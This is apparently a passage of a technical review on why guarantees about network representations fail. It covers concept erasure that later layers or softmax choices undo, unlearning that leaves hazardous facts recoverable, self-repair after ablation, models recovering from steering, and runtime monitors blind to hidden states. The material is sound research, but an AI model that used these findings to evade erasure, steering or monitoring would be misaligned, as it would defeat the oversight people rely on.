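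The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to fit the eraser, but only approximately for new data. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies encoded by BERT. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, the difference rose to 0.158. Both versions of the classifier used the same erased vectors, so the guarantee did not determine how differently they treated men and women.

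### What no later layer can restore

A stronger guarantee comes from the data-processing inequality. If the concept can influence the output only through z, then

I(concept; output) ≤ I(concept; z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If I(concept; z) is zero, z has the same distribution for every value of the concept. The later layers then perform the same computation on the same distribution of inputs, so their outputs have the same distribution too. No later layer can restore the concept, however large or nonlinear it is.

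This argument requires z to be a complete cut. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample for partial views. Two fair coins are tossed, and z is 1 if they land differently and 0 if they match. On its own, z contains no information about the second coin, but a later computation that also receives the result of the first coin can work out the second exactly.

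The argument also requires z to have the same whole distribution for each value of the concept, whereas LEACE equalises only the average. The inequality does not hold for the information that a linear predictor can use. A later nonlinear step can increase that information by turning a pattern that linear predictors cannot use into one that they can.

### Four quadrants and a softmax

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show how little nonlinearity is needed to recover erased information. Suppose an erased representation has four equally likely values. The concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). This is an exclusive-or pattern: the concept depends on whether the two signs differ, so neither sign alone reveals it. Both groups average (0, 0), so the representation is linearly guarded.

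A softmax classifier with four classes, one for each quadrant, can recover the concept. Its weight vectors are α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.5%, and at each of the other points it gives the class for that point's quadrant the same probability. The predicted class therefore identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept.

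The four scores are linear functions of the representation, so they are still guarded. The concept leaks when the classifier picks the largest score. A language model ends with the same kind of step, a softmax over its vocabulary, so its choice of token can reveal a concept even if the last hidden vector is linearly guarded for it.

A classifier with only two answers reveals less, but still some information. The rule "x₁ + x₂ > 1" is true only at (1, 1), so the concept is always present when the answer is yes. Someone who sees only the answers can guess the concept correctly 75% of the time. Linear guardedness allows this because it limits average loss, not accuracy.

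Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under a different premise, the guarantee carries over to a downstream linear classifier with two answers. The concept must be binary, and the representation must be guarded against linear classifiers that round their confidence to one of two fixed probabilities, δ or 1 − δ. If these classifiers can extract less than ε of information about the concept from the representation, they can also extract less than ε from the downstream answer. This holds because guessing the concept from that answer amounts to applying another rounded linear classifier to the representation, which the premise already covers.

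A companion result assumes that the concept is present in half of all cases and that no linear classifier can detect it with an accuracy more than ε above 50%. The rate at which any linear classifier outputs yes then differs by at most 2ε between cases with and without the concept, or 4 percentage points if ε is 2. This assumption is much stronger than the two groups having equal averages. At ε = 0, every flat boundary has the same fraction of each group on a given side, which is possible only if the two distributions are identical.

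The negative theorem concerns classifiers with more than two classes. It assumes log-linear guardedness, the version of the definition for predictors that turn linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does. If flat boundaries divide the space into K regions, and the concept has a single value within each region, then the predictions of some K-class softmax classifier reveal the concept almost completely, as in the four-quadrant example. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but ordinary training may not find it.

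Experiments on the BERT biographies agree with both theorems. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender with RLACE, a method that trains an eraser against a linear adversary, until linear classifiers were at most 2% more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished two professions then leaked little about gender. When the researchers trained softmax classifiers specifically to leak gender, four to eight classes were enough to recover it perfectly.

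### Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis

A concept can also remain readable to linear predictors that are given other information about the input. He and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In their scenario, the hospital shares embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

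The diagnosis alone is a good predictor of whether an image shows a tube. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. To measure what the embedding adds to the diagnosis, He and colleagues therefore compare only images with the same diagnosis. They use the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance.

The table gives the results for an encoder trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is their proposed remedy. Except in the linear attacker's column, the tube scores come from the better of a linear and a nonlinear attacker:

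| Embeddings | Tube, all images | Tube, same diagnosis | Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | Pneumothorax, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.822 | 0.907 |
| LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.624 | 0.865 |

LEACE passed two common audits. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. The attack on all images scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that an attacker could reach from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings revealed a good deal about treatment.

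He and colleagues prove that some linear leakage of this kind is unavoidable if the embeddings remain linearly useful for a task associated with the concept. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with pneumothorax and 0 for the others, and the tube does not affect the score within either diagnosis. The score then averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Global guardedness requires these averages to be equal. The eraser can equalize them by lowering the scores of images with a tube by 0.77, but then the tube can be detected from the score within each diagnosis. The lower scores also make pneumothorax harder to detect specifically in patients with a tube, which explains the large loss in the last column.

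TC-LEACE, or task-conditional LEACE, equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. It is a single affine map, so the hospital can apply it to new images without knowing their diagnosis. By design, it keeps the part of the association that follows from the diagnosis, so the attack on all images succeeds more often than after LEACE. But it recovers about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear pneumothorax classifier lost under LEACE.

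On new images, TC-LEACE and LEACE were about equally effective at reducing leakage within a diagnosis. One reason is that few patients have a tube without pneumothorax, so TC-LEACE had only about 100 such images to learn from. When the researchers fitted both erasers on the same embeddings that would be released, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Neither method protects against nonlinear attackers. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage, depending on the encoder. TC-LEACE made those embeddings more useful mainly for strongly associated pairs.

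### Erasure at one layer

In a deep network, the layers after an eraser can make the erased concept readable to linear probes again. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, observed this in AION-1, which they used to estimate a galaxy's redshift. They applied LEACE after the first of 12 blocks to erase information about the galaxy's spatial extent. The share of variation in extent that a linear probe could explain fell from 0.903 to 0. After the next attention step it was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited network.

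The erasure applied to the average of the vectors at all 585 token positions. Attention is nonlinear and works on the individual vectors, so equal averages do not limit what it can extract. After the erasure, the score of a linear probe for redshift at the end of the network still fell from 0.918 to 0.865, while a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. The network evidently used the erased direction, and the information later layers recovered only partly replaced it.

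*Inference Dynamics* (2026) gives three reasons why a visual cue can keep affecting an image classifier's decision when a linear probe can barely detect it. The network may encode the cue nonlinearly, spread it over other units, or have used it in earlier computation.

Tests on language models also find effects on behaviour, but these vary with the layer. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT, its ability to fill in missing words changed only slightly up to layer 8 and fell most at layer 11. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation information at layer 6 of BERT cut accuracy from 59% to 45.7%. Another test in that paper could not detect any drop because the model started at 96.3%.

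*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares LEACE with a softer filter that only shrinks certain directions. A newly fitted linear probe can undo the shrinking by using larger weights, whereas LEACE reduces what such a probe can read. The study generated no text after erasure, so it does not show whether the model's answers would change.

### Unlearning and generated answers

Unlearning methods try to remove specific facts from a trained language model. The data-processing inequality is of little use here. A fact is a fixed answer to a question, so any representation that identifies the question also determines the answer, even in a model that never learned it. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned the fact from one that has not. The relevant test is whether the model's own later layers, or an attacker's decoder, can produce the answer. Later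 layers may also store the fact in their weights, which an edit to z does not change.

*TULIP* (2026) tests where a model forms its answer. The researchers took one hidden vector from a middle layer of a model that knew certain facts and put it into a model that had never seen them, which then produced the answers. The second model's later layers could not have supplied the facts, so the transplanted vector must already have determined the answers. An edit to later layers can block the answer, but the knowledge remains available in the hidden state.

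Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) pushes a network's hidden states for unwanted material away from their usual values and tries to preserve the rest. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested it on questions about 20 invented authors. RMU reduced the share of answers that contained the correct fact from 26.7% to 17.4%. But with 64 sampled answers per question, a leakage score was higher after RMU (96.7) than for the original model (84.3). Fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten material brought the share of correct single answers back to 26.4%.

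The researchers also trained a new output layer, or decoder, to generate answers from the hidden states at each depth, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. On questions about hazardous biology, RMU had done well in earlier tests with linear probes and multiple-choice questions, but the decoders recovered more from its hidden states than from those of two methods with worse multiple-choice results. A decoder can combine information to write a full answer, whereas the linear probe only had to pick among a few options.

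Reisizadeh and colleagues propose training the model against the best decoder they can find. On the invented authors, this reduced correct single answers to 13.0%, the 64-answer leakage score to 73.7, and correct answers after fine-tuning to 20.4%. No other method they compared did better on any of these measures, but the model still leaks many of the facts.

A network can produce harmless outputs and still retain the information that was meant to be erased. For example, if shifting the last hidden vector in some direction raises every logit by the same amount, the softmax cancels the change, so the text stays the same even if that direction encodes the information. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found classifiers whose accuracy on the forgotten classes had dropped to nearly zero, although linear probes could still identify those classes.

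The measured effect of erasure also depends on the question format. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that erasure lowered accuracy much more when the models had to write an answer than when they chose from four options. Guessing explains part of the difference, since it gives 25% accuracy on the multiple-choice test, but the models may also still recognise answers they no longer write.

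### Erasing at every layer

The main argument for linear erasure is that networks often represent concepts linearly, so removing the linear information about a concept can remove most of what a network uses. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) supports this for syntax. The study applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, to models trained for translation and semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal representations of their meaning. The results indicated that most of the syntactic information these models used was linear. Word-by-word translation, which doesn't need syntax, became only slightly worse after the erasure.

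Because later layers can recover erased information, Belrose and colleagues erase it at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the erased vectors to the next layer, fit another eraser there, and continue through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network could fail, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

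They used this method to erase part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). For LLaMA-30B, the figure rose from 0.62 to 1.96. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62, so the models depended on the linear part-of-speech information. An older eraser that makes larger edits raised the figure to 3.16, worse than the 2.90 from predicting with token frequencies alone. Small edits therefore matter when researchers want to attribute a change in behaviour to one concept.

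When a layer restores a concept in linear form, scrubbing removes that linear form at the next eraser. In AION-1, a second eraser after the attention step could remove the linear signal that had returned. But each eraser guarantees only equal averages. A nonlinear layer can use an exclusive-or pattern in the vectors it receives, and the final softmax can turn such a pattern into a choice of token. Belrose and colleagues warn that a network trained with erasers in place might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. They call for tests on narrower concepts that check whether behaviour changes as intended.

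An eraser that works against every nonlinear predictor would solve this problem, but *MUtE* (2026) describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge. Earlier methods based on one family of nonlinear predictors often failed against another. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains new classifiers after erasure to measure how much of the concept remains and how useful the representation still is. It finds that removing more of the concept makes the representation less useful, and a classifier outside the test might still recover more of the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and a designer without the key could not find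 and remove it.

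## Later layers that compensate for a change

Erasure and steering edit a vector partway through the network, and the later layers compute from the edited vector. These layers sometimes offset part of the edit, which researchers call self-repair. If a guarantee doesn't account for self-repair, the edit may change behaviour much less than the guarantee implies.

### Direct effect and total effect

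Researchers usually study self-repair through ablation, which replaces one component's output while the network runs, without changing the network's weights. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output, and resample ablation with its output on some other text. The component is often an attention head, one of several units in an attention layer that move information between token positions.

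Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final sum. A token's logit is therefore approximately a sum with one term per component. A component's term is its direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets all later layers recompute their outputs.

Suppose head A has a direct effect of 2 logits on the correct token. Ablating it removes those 2 logits, but a later unit B also changes its output. In both of these invented cases, the logit falls by only 0.8:

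| | Other components | Head A | Later unit B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup: intact | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B is a backup: A ablated | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| B opposes A: intact | 3 | 2 | −1.2 | 3.8 |
| B opposes A: A ablated | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Here the logit changes by −0.8 and A's direct effect by −2, so self-repair is −0.8 − (−2) = 1.2. The drop of 0.8 is consistent with B being either a backup, which is inactive until A is ablated, or an opposing unit, which cancels 60% of A's contribution and stops when A is ablated.

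### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case of this compensation came from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that mention two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the correct next word is "Mary". The correct name's logit was higher than the other name's in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

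Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure direct effects and find the heads responsible. This method replaces a head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that avoid other attention heads. Three heads, the name movers, had a large positive effect. They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, several later heads that normally contribute little, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name instead.

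Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups restore. On their sentences, the intact model preferred the correct name by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response caused part of the recovery.

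Gong and colleagues also prove that such a backup can be impossible to find in an intact network. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activations, the same derivatives and no effect when ablated alone, and differ only after the main component is removed. In GPT-2 Small, the best score computed from the intact model separated backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.665. Scoring heads by how much their ablation effect grew once the name movers were removed raised the AUC to 0.941. An auditor who ablates components one at a time could therefore overlook those that matter most after an edit.

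Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, find a related problem with activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input. The measured effect combines the component's own influence with interactions that depend on the state of other components. In the GPT-2 name task, these interactions made some attention heads look irrelevant and others look more important than they were.

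McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation between whole layers of a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave the model prompts that require a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced one layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 this way increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

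In the same experiment, late MLP layers, which process each token position separately, lowered the logit of the model's preferred token before the ablation, and lowered it less afterwards.

McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and would have made backups more likely to develop.

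### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families, using a million tokens of training text for most of the smaller models. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

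Part of the repair did not come from any attention head or MLP layer. Before computing logits, a language model applies LayerNorm or a similar step, which divides the final vector by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later layers after it, the change in the logit is

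(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though the remaining components' outputs have not changed. Apart from constant offsets in some models, this final step multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can restore the model's confidence but cannot change which token ranks first.

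For one head in a small model, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of tokens after resample ablation and for all tokens after zero ablation. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. This average covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head has its largest direct effect. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they describe the estimate as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

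Rushing and Nanda's other mechanism is anti-erasure, in which individual neurons that opposed a head's effect do so less after the head is ablated. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the final MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the most active of them restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. For one head in a smaller model, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one simple explanation.

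### A response that is already present

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later units respond to a signal at a fixed rate all the time, and that ablation merely reveals this by changing the signal. A single ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two states. A unit that switches on abruptly when half the signal is gone could give the same two measurements as one that responds gradually. The researchers therefore varied the signal in steps.

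Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether simple statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The dose λ describes the activation of these core neurons. It is 1 at their normal activation for the statement, −1 at their activation for the partner, and 0 halfway between.

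To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement under the mirrored dose. The contribution is the amount by which this lowers the margin of the correct answer. A negative contribution means that the unit was working against the correct answer. They propose that

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons and γ is the unit's rate of response. Units with negative γ are counterweights, which offset a change in the signal, and units with positive γ are relays, which pass it on.

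For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, the fitted line on true statements is −0.404 − 0.399λ:

- With the signal intact (λ = 1), the contribution is −0.404 − 0.399 = −0.80.
- With half of it left (λ = 0.5), it is −0.404 − 0.200 = −0.60.
- With none left (λ = 0), it is −0.40.
- With the signal reversed (λ = −1), it is −0.404 + 0.399, or about 0.

An experimenter who compared only the first and third values would record 0.40 logits of self-repair. But the neuron only pushed against the correct answer less as the signal weakened, at the same rate throughout, and never pushed towards it.

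Both versions of unit B in the table of invented numbers also fit this form, with λ = 1 when A is intact and λ = 0 when it is absent. In both, γ = −1.2, and "own" is 1.2 for the backup and 0 for the opposing unit. The law therefore covers units that help after an ablation, provided their response grows steadily with the loss.

Of 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. At these unseen doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation (R²), depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth and grows with the dose, but not that it is linear, because the new doses lay between the fitted ones and a slightly curved line predicted them better. Beyond λ = −1, the response levelled off and the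 law usually failed.

The doses also help to explain why earlier results were so noisy, because the same ablation method can apply very different doses to different prompts. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is well past a complete reversal. If the activations are 3 and −3, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = 0.

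The law also held for much of the GPT-2 name task. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two name movers and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all of these counteracted changes in the signal. They included five of the seven backup name movers in those layers. The strongest was a negative name mover with a slope of −0.89, and the next strongest had a slope of −0.13.

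These tests cover a narrow range of behaviour. The main experiments use one kind of question and read the answer from a single token, so they do not show how compensation works in long replies. The researchers also chose later units whose weights raise or lower the logits of words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere.

### Two figures for the role of rescaling

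Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they measured. Rushing and Nanda reported 30%, but that is a share of a different quantity, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

In the earlier numerical example, a 2% rescaling added 0.3 to a logit of 15, which is 60% of the ablated head's direct effect of 0.5. If a later unit's contribution rises from −1.2 to 0 in the same run, a 2% rescaling would move the original −1.2 to −1.224, a change 2% as large as the unit's response and in the wrong direction. Rescaling can therefore make up much of the loss in the final logit while explaining almost none of the change in a particular unit. It also cannot change a contribution's sign, so it cannot explain why many of the units in the experiment went from negative to positive at large enough doses.

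The interventions also differed. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, but replacing a signal with its opposite can lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues state that their result does not apply to ablations that delete a component, where researchers still need to control for rescaling. They checked one later neuron in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model. The 4.5% figure came from the most extreme dose, and the largest share at λ = −1 was 0.6%.

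In a third measurement, Gong and colleagues did delete components. When they held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effect, so rescaling caused some of the apparent growth but not most of it.

### What a proof has to include

A proof that covers the whole computation does not have to treat self-repair separately. Editing the input to the later layers does not change the functions they apply, so a bound computed through those layers already includes their response. Ablating a head in a later layer does change those functions, so the verifier has to analyse the edited network.

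Compensation can still make a bound looser. If head A contributes an amount a between 0 and 2 and the opposing unit contributes −0.6a, their sum is 0.4a, which lies between 0 and 0.8. Interval bounds are computed for each contribution separately and then added, which gives a range from −1.2 to 2. Linear bounds keep the shared variable a and give the exact range.

An argument that assumes the later layers' outputs stay fixed can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a harmful token leads a harmless one by 1.5 logits, head A contributes 2 logits to the harmful token, and an engineer ablates A. If the later layers' outputs stayed fixed, the harmless token would then lead by 0.5. But if the later layers compensate so that the harmful token loses only 0.8 logits, it still leads by 0.7.

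The dose law could improve the engineer's estimate, but it cannot certify the result, because its slopes are averages over a set of statements rather than worst-case limits. The weights can help the engineer choose which units to examine. Ahmad and colleagues found that a unit's slope tended to be steeper when its input weights were closely aligned with the core neuron's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

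### Signals that drift back after steering

Later layers can also undo a steering edit. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several passes. Probes could read from a single hidden vector how much of the text the model had filled in. When the researchers shifted this signal at layer 6 of one such model, LLaDA, most probe readings at the final layers were nearly the same as without steering. Only steering toward extreme targets, such as "completely filled in", left a lasting difference.

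A certificate for the probe at layer 6 would have held for the steered vectors but guaranteed little about the output. Steering at layer 29 had a much stronger effect on the model's predictions than steering at layer 6. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the model recomputes the signal several times. It can do this because changing the vectors at layer 6 leaves the masked tokens in the input.

Other steering edits last longer. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) is one of the papers that followed an edit through the network.

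That paper found that a change at layer 16 was still visible at layers 20 to 31. But changing the vector for one token had little effect on the internal state at the next step, so the paper recommends repeating the edit throughout generation.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether later layers turn an added steering vector into a change that lasts without it, by adding the vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, this removed the intended effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around layers 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. The effect depended on the vector itself for most of the computation, so anything that cancels the vector before that point would also cancel the effect.

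*VERS* (2026) applies steering edits at every paragraph break in a reasoning model's answer, and their effect did not fade as the answer went on. Across 1.93 million generated tokens, the edits strongly changed the probabilities of the tokens right after a break, which made up about 1% of the total. They had very little influence on the other tokens through the stored internal states.

A single edit can have a lasting effect if it changes the text, because the changed words stay in the context and influence the rest of the answer. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the last token of a harmful prompt made a model begin with "Sorry" and then continue to refuse without further steering. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short opening kept most of the control of steering the whole answer.

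### Recovery in the text

Text can also lead a model away from the steered behaviour. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them toward an unrelated subject. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, even though the steering was still active at every token.

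Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Instructing the largest model to stop and return to the topic when it went off course raised its rate to 14.8%. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they exclude any recovery that happens without comment.

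The off-topic text alone can make the model restart its answer. McKenzie and colleagues gave the model, without steering, the beginning of an answer it had written under steering, and it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. Under steering, it did so in 2% to 3% of cases in the matched test. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones, so steering made recovery harder but did not prevent it.

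The corrected text then helped the model stay on topic. Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 for relevance with no prepared opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 when they contained the model's own correction. Having relevant text to continue from explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's wording or from internal mechanisms. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, which suggests that internal mechanisms contribute.

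### Harmful and protective behaviour

Compensation can preserve either harmful or protective behaviour, depending on which signal an edit changes. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. The researchers ablated these heads to make the models refuse more harmful requests, and they name self-repair as one reason ablation alone cannot achieve the best results. They cannot simply ablate more heads, because removing too many can make the generated text collapse.

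Compensation can also protect a model from an attacker who edits its activations. Suppose a refusal leads a harmful answer by 1.5 logits, and one head contributes 2 logits to the refusal. Without compensation, ablating that head would erase the lead, but if compensation limits the loss to 0.8, the model still refuses. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that resistance to steering could block some attacks but also interfere with steering meant to make a model safer. They tested only steering toward irrelevant subjects, so their recovery rates may not apply to steering toward harmful content or toward honesty.

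## Unsafe states that an encoder cannot tell from safe ones

Self-repair takes place after the representation, but a robot's certificate can also fail because of what the encoder leaves out. If a safe and an unsafe state have the same representation, a latent score gives both the same value and a filter makes the same decision for both, as Mootz and colleagues note in their work on conservatism. How much this matters depends on how the missing quantity affects safety and how it changes over time.

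### Fibers

The fiber of a representation z is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to z. The warehouse cart's encoder returns only the cart's position, so the fiber of z = 0.5 contains every state in which the cart is at 0.5 m, whatever its overhang.

A latent score is constant along a fiber, but true safety can vary. A certificate requires φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every reachable state x, so it must satisfy

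φ(z) ≤ the lowest h(x) among the reachable states on the fiber of z

This is why the cart's score assumes the longest overhang. The score only has to cover reachable states, so a designer who knows that no load overhangs by more than 0.2 m need not allow for a ladder. The designer has to get this limit from outside the representation, because z contains no information about the overhang.

Two states on the same fiber may later have different representations. If a cart with a long load accelerated more slowly than one with a short load, their positions would soon differ, and a monitor could use the difference to tell them apart. Mootz and colleagues call two starting states indistinguishable if they produce the same representation at all later times. The controller receives only z, so it takes the same actions from both.

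Subtracting a fixed amount from the score is enough for the cart because its overhang never changes. If the hidden quantity kept growing, and safety kept falling as it grew, no fixed amount would be enough.

### A system that has no certificate

Mootz and colleagues prove this with a system that has a visible coordinate x₁ and a hidden coordinate x₂. The encoder keeps only the visible one, so z = x₁. With control input u, the coordinates change as follows:

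dx₁/dt = u + c x₂

dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂

The constant c sets how strongly the hidden coordinate affects the visible one, and b sets the effect in the other direction. Left alone, the hidden coordinate decays if a is positive and grows if a is negative. The function h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ measures true safety.

Let c = 0 and a = −1, and suppose that x₁ starts at 0 and the controller always outputs u = 0. The visible coordinate then stays at 0. The hidden one grows at a rate equal to its own size, so if it starts at 0.1, it equals 0.1eᵗ after t seconds. True safety is therefore 1 − 0.05eᵗ, while the latent barrier φ(z) = 1 − z stays at 1:

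| Time (s) | Representation | Latent barrier | Hidden coordinate | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.01 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 5.46 | −1.73 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 14.84 | −6.42 |

True safety crosses zero when eᵗ = 20, just before 3 seconds.

Every check in the latent space succeeds. The barrier never falls, so it satisfies the barrier condition. The latent model predicts dz/dt = u, which is how z moves when c = 0, so the latent-model error is zero.

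Choosing a different latent function does not help. A certificate's value at z = 0 would have to be at most 1 − 0.05eᵗ for every t, which is impossible because that bound falls without limit as t grows. A score that is always negative would never call an unsafe state safe, but it would also reject the system when the hidden coordinate starts at 0, even though true safety then stays at 1 forever. A guarantee for a limited time is still possible. If the hidden coordinate starts at 0.1 or less, true safety is at least 0.63 for the first two seconds.

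A runtime monitor that uses only the history of representations and actions cannot detect the failure either. The run in the table and a run in which the hidden coordinate starts at 0 both produce z = 0 and u = 0 at every moment, so the monitor receives the same data in both. Whatever its size or memory, it must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. A monitor that tracks the latent model's prediction errors would record zeros throughout. Detecting the difference requires a different encoder or an additional sensor.

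The example is consistent with the transfer theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, which requires the certified region to lie inside the latent safe set. In the example, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the latent safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

In practice, two states may produce slightly different observations. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on how well a filter can judge an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in the other. The chance of wrongly allowing the action, the chance of wrongly refusing it and the statistical distance between the two states' observations must add up to at least 1. If the observations are identical, the distance is 0, and a filter that allows the action at most 5% of the time in the unsafe state must refuse it at least 95% of the time in the safe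 state. The robot can still operate safely if some other action is safe in both states, or if its designers can prove that the unsafe state never arises.

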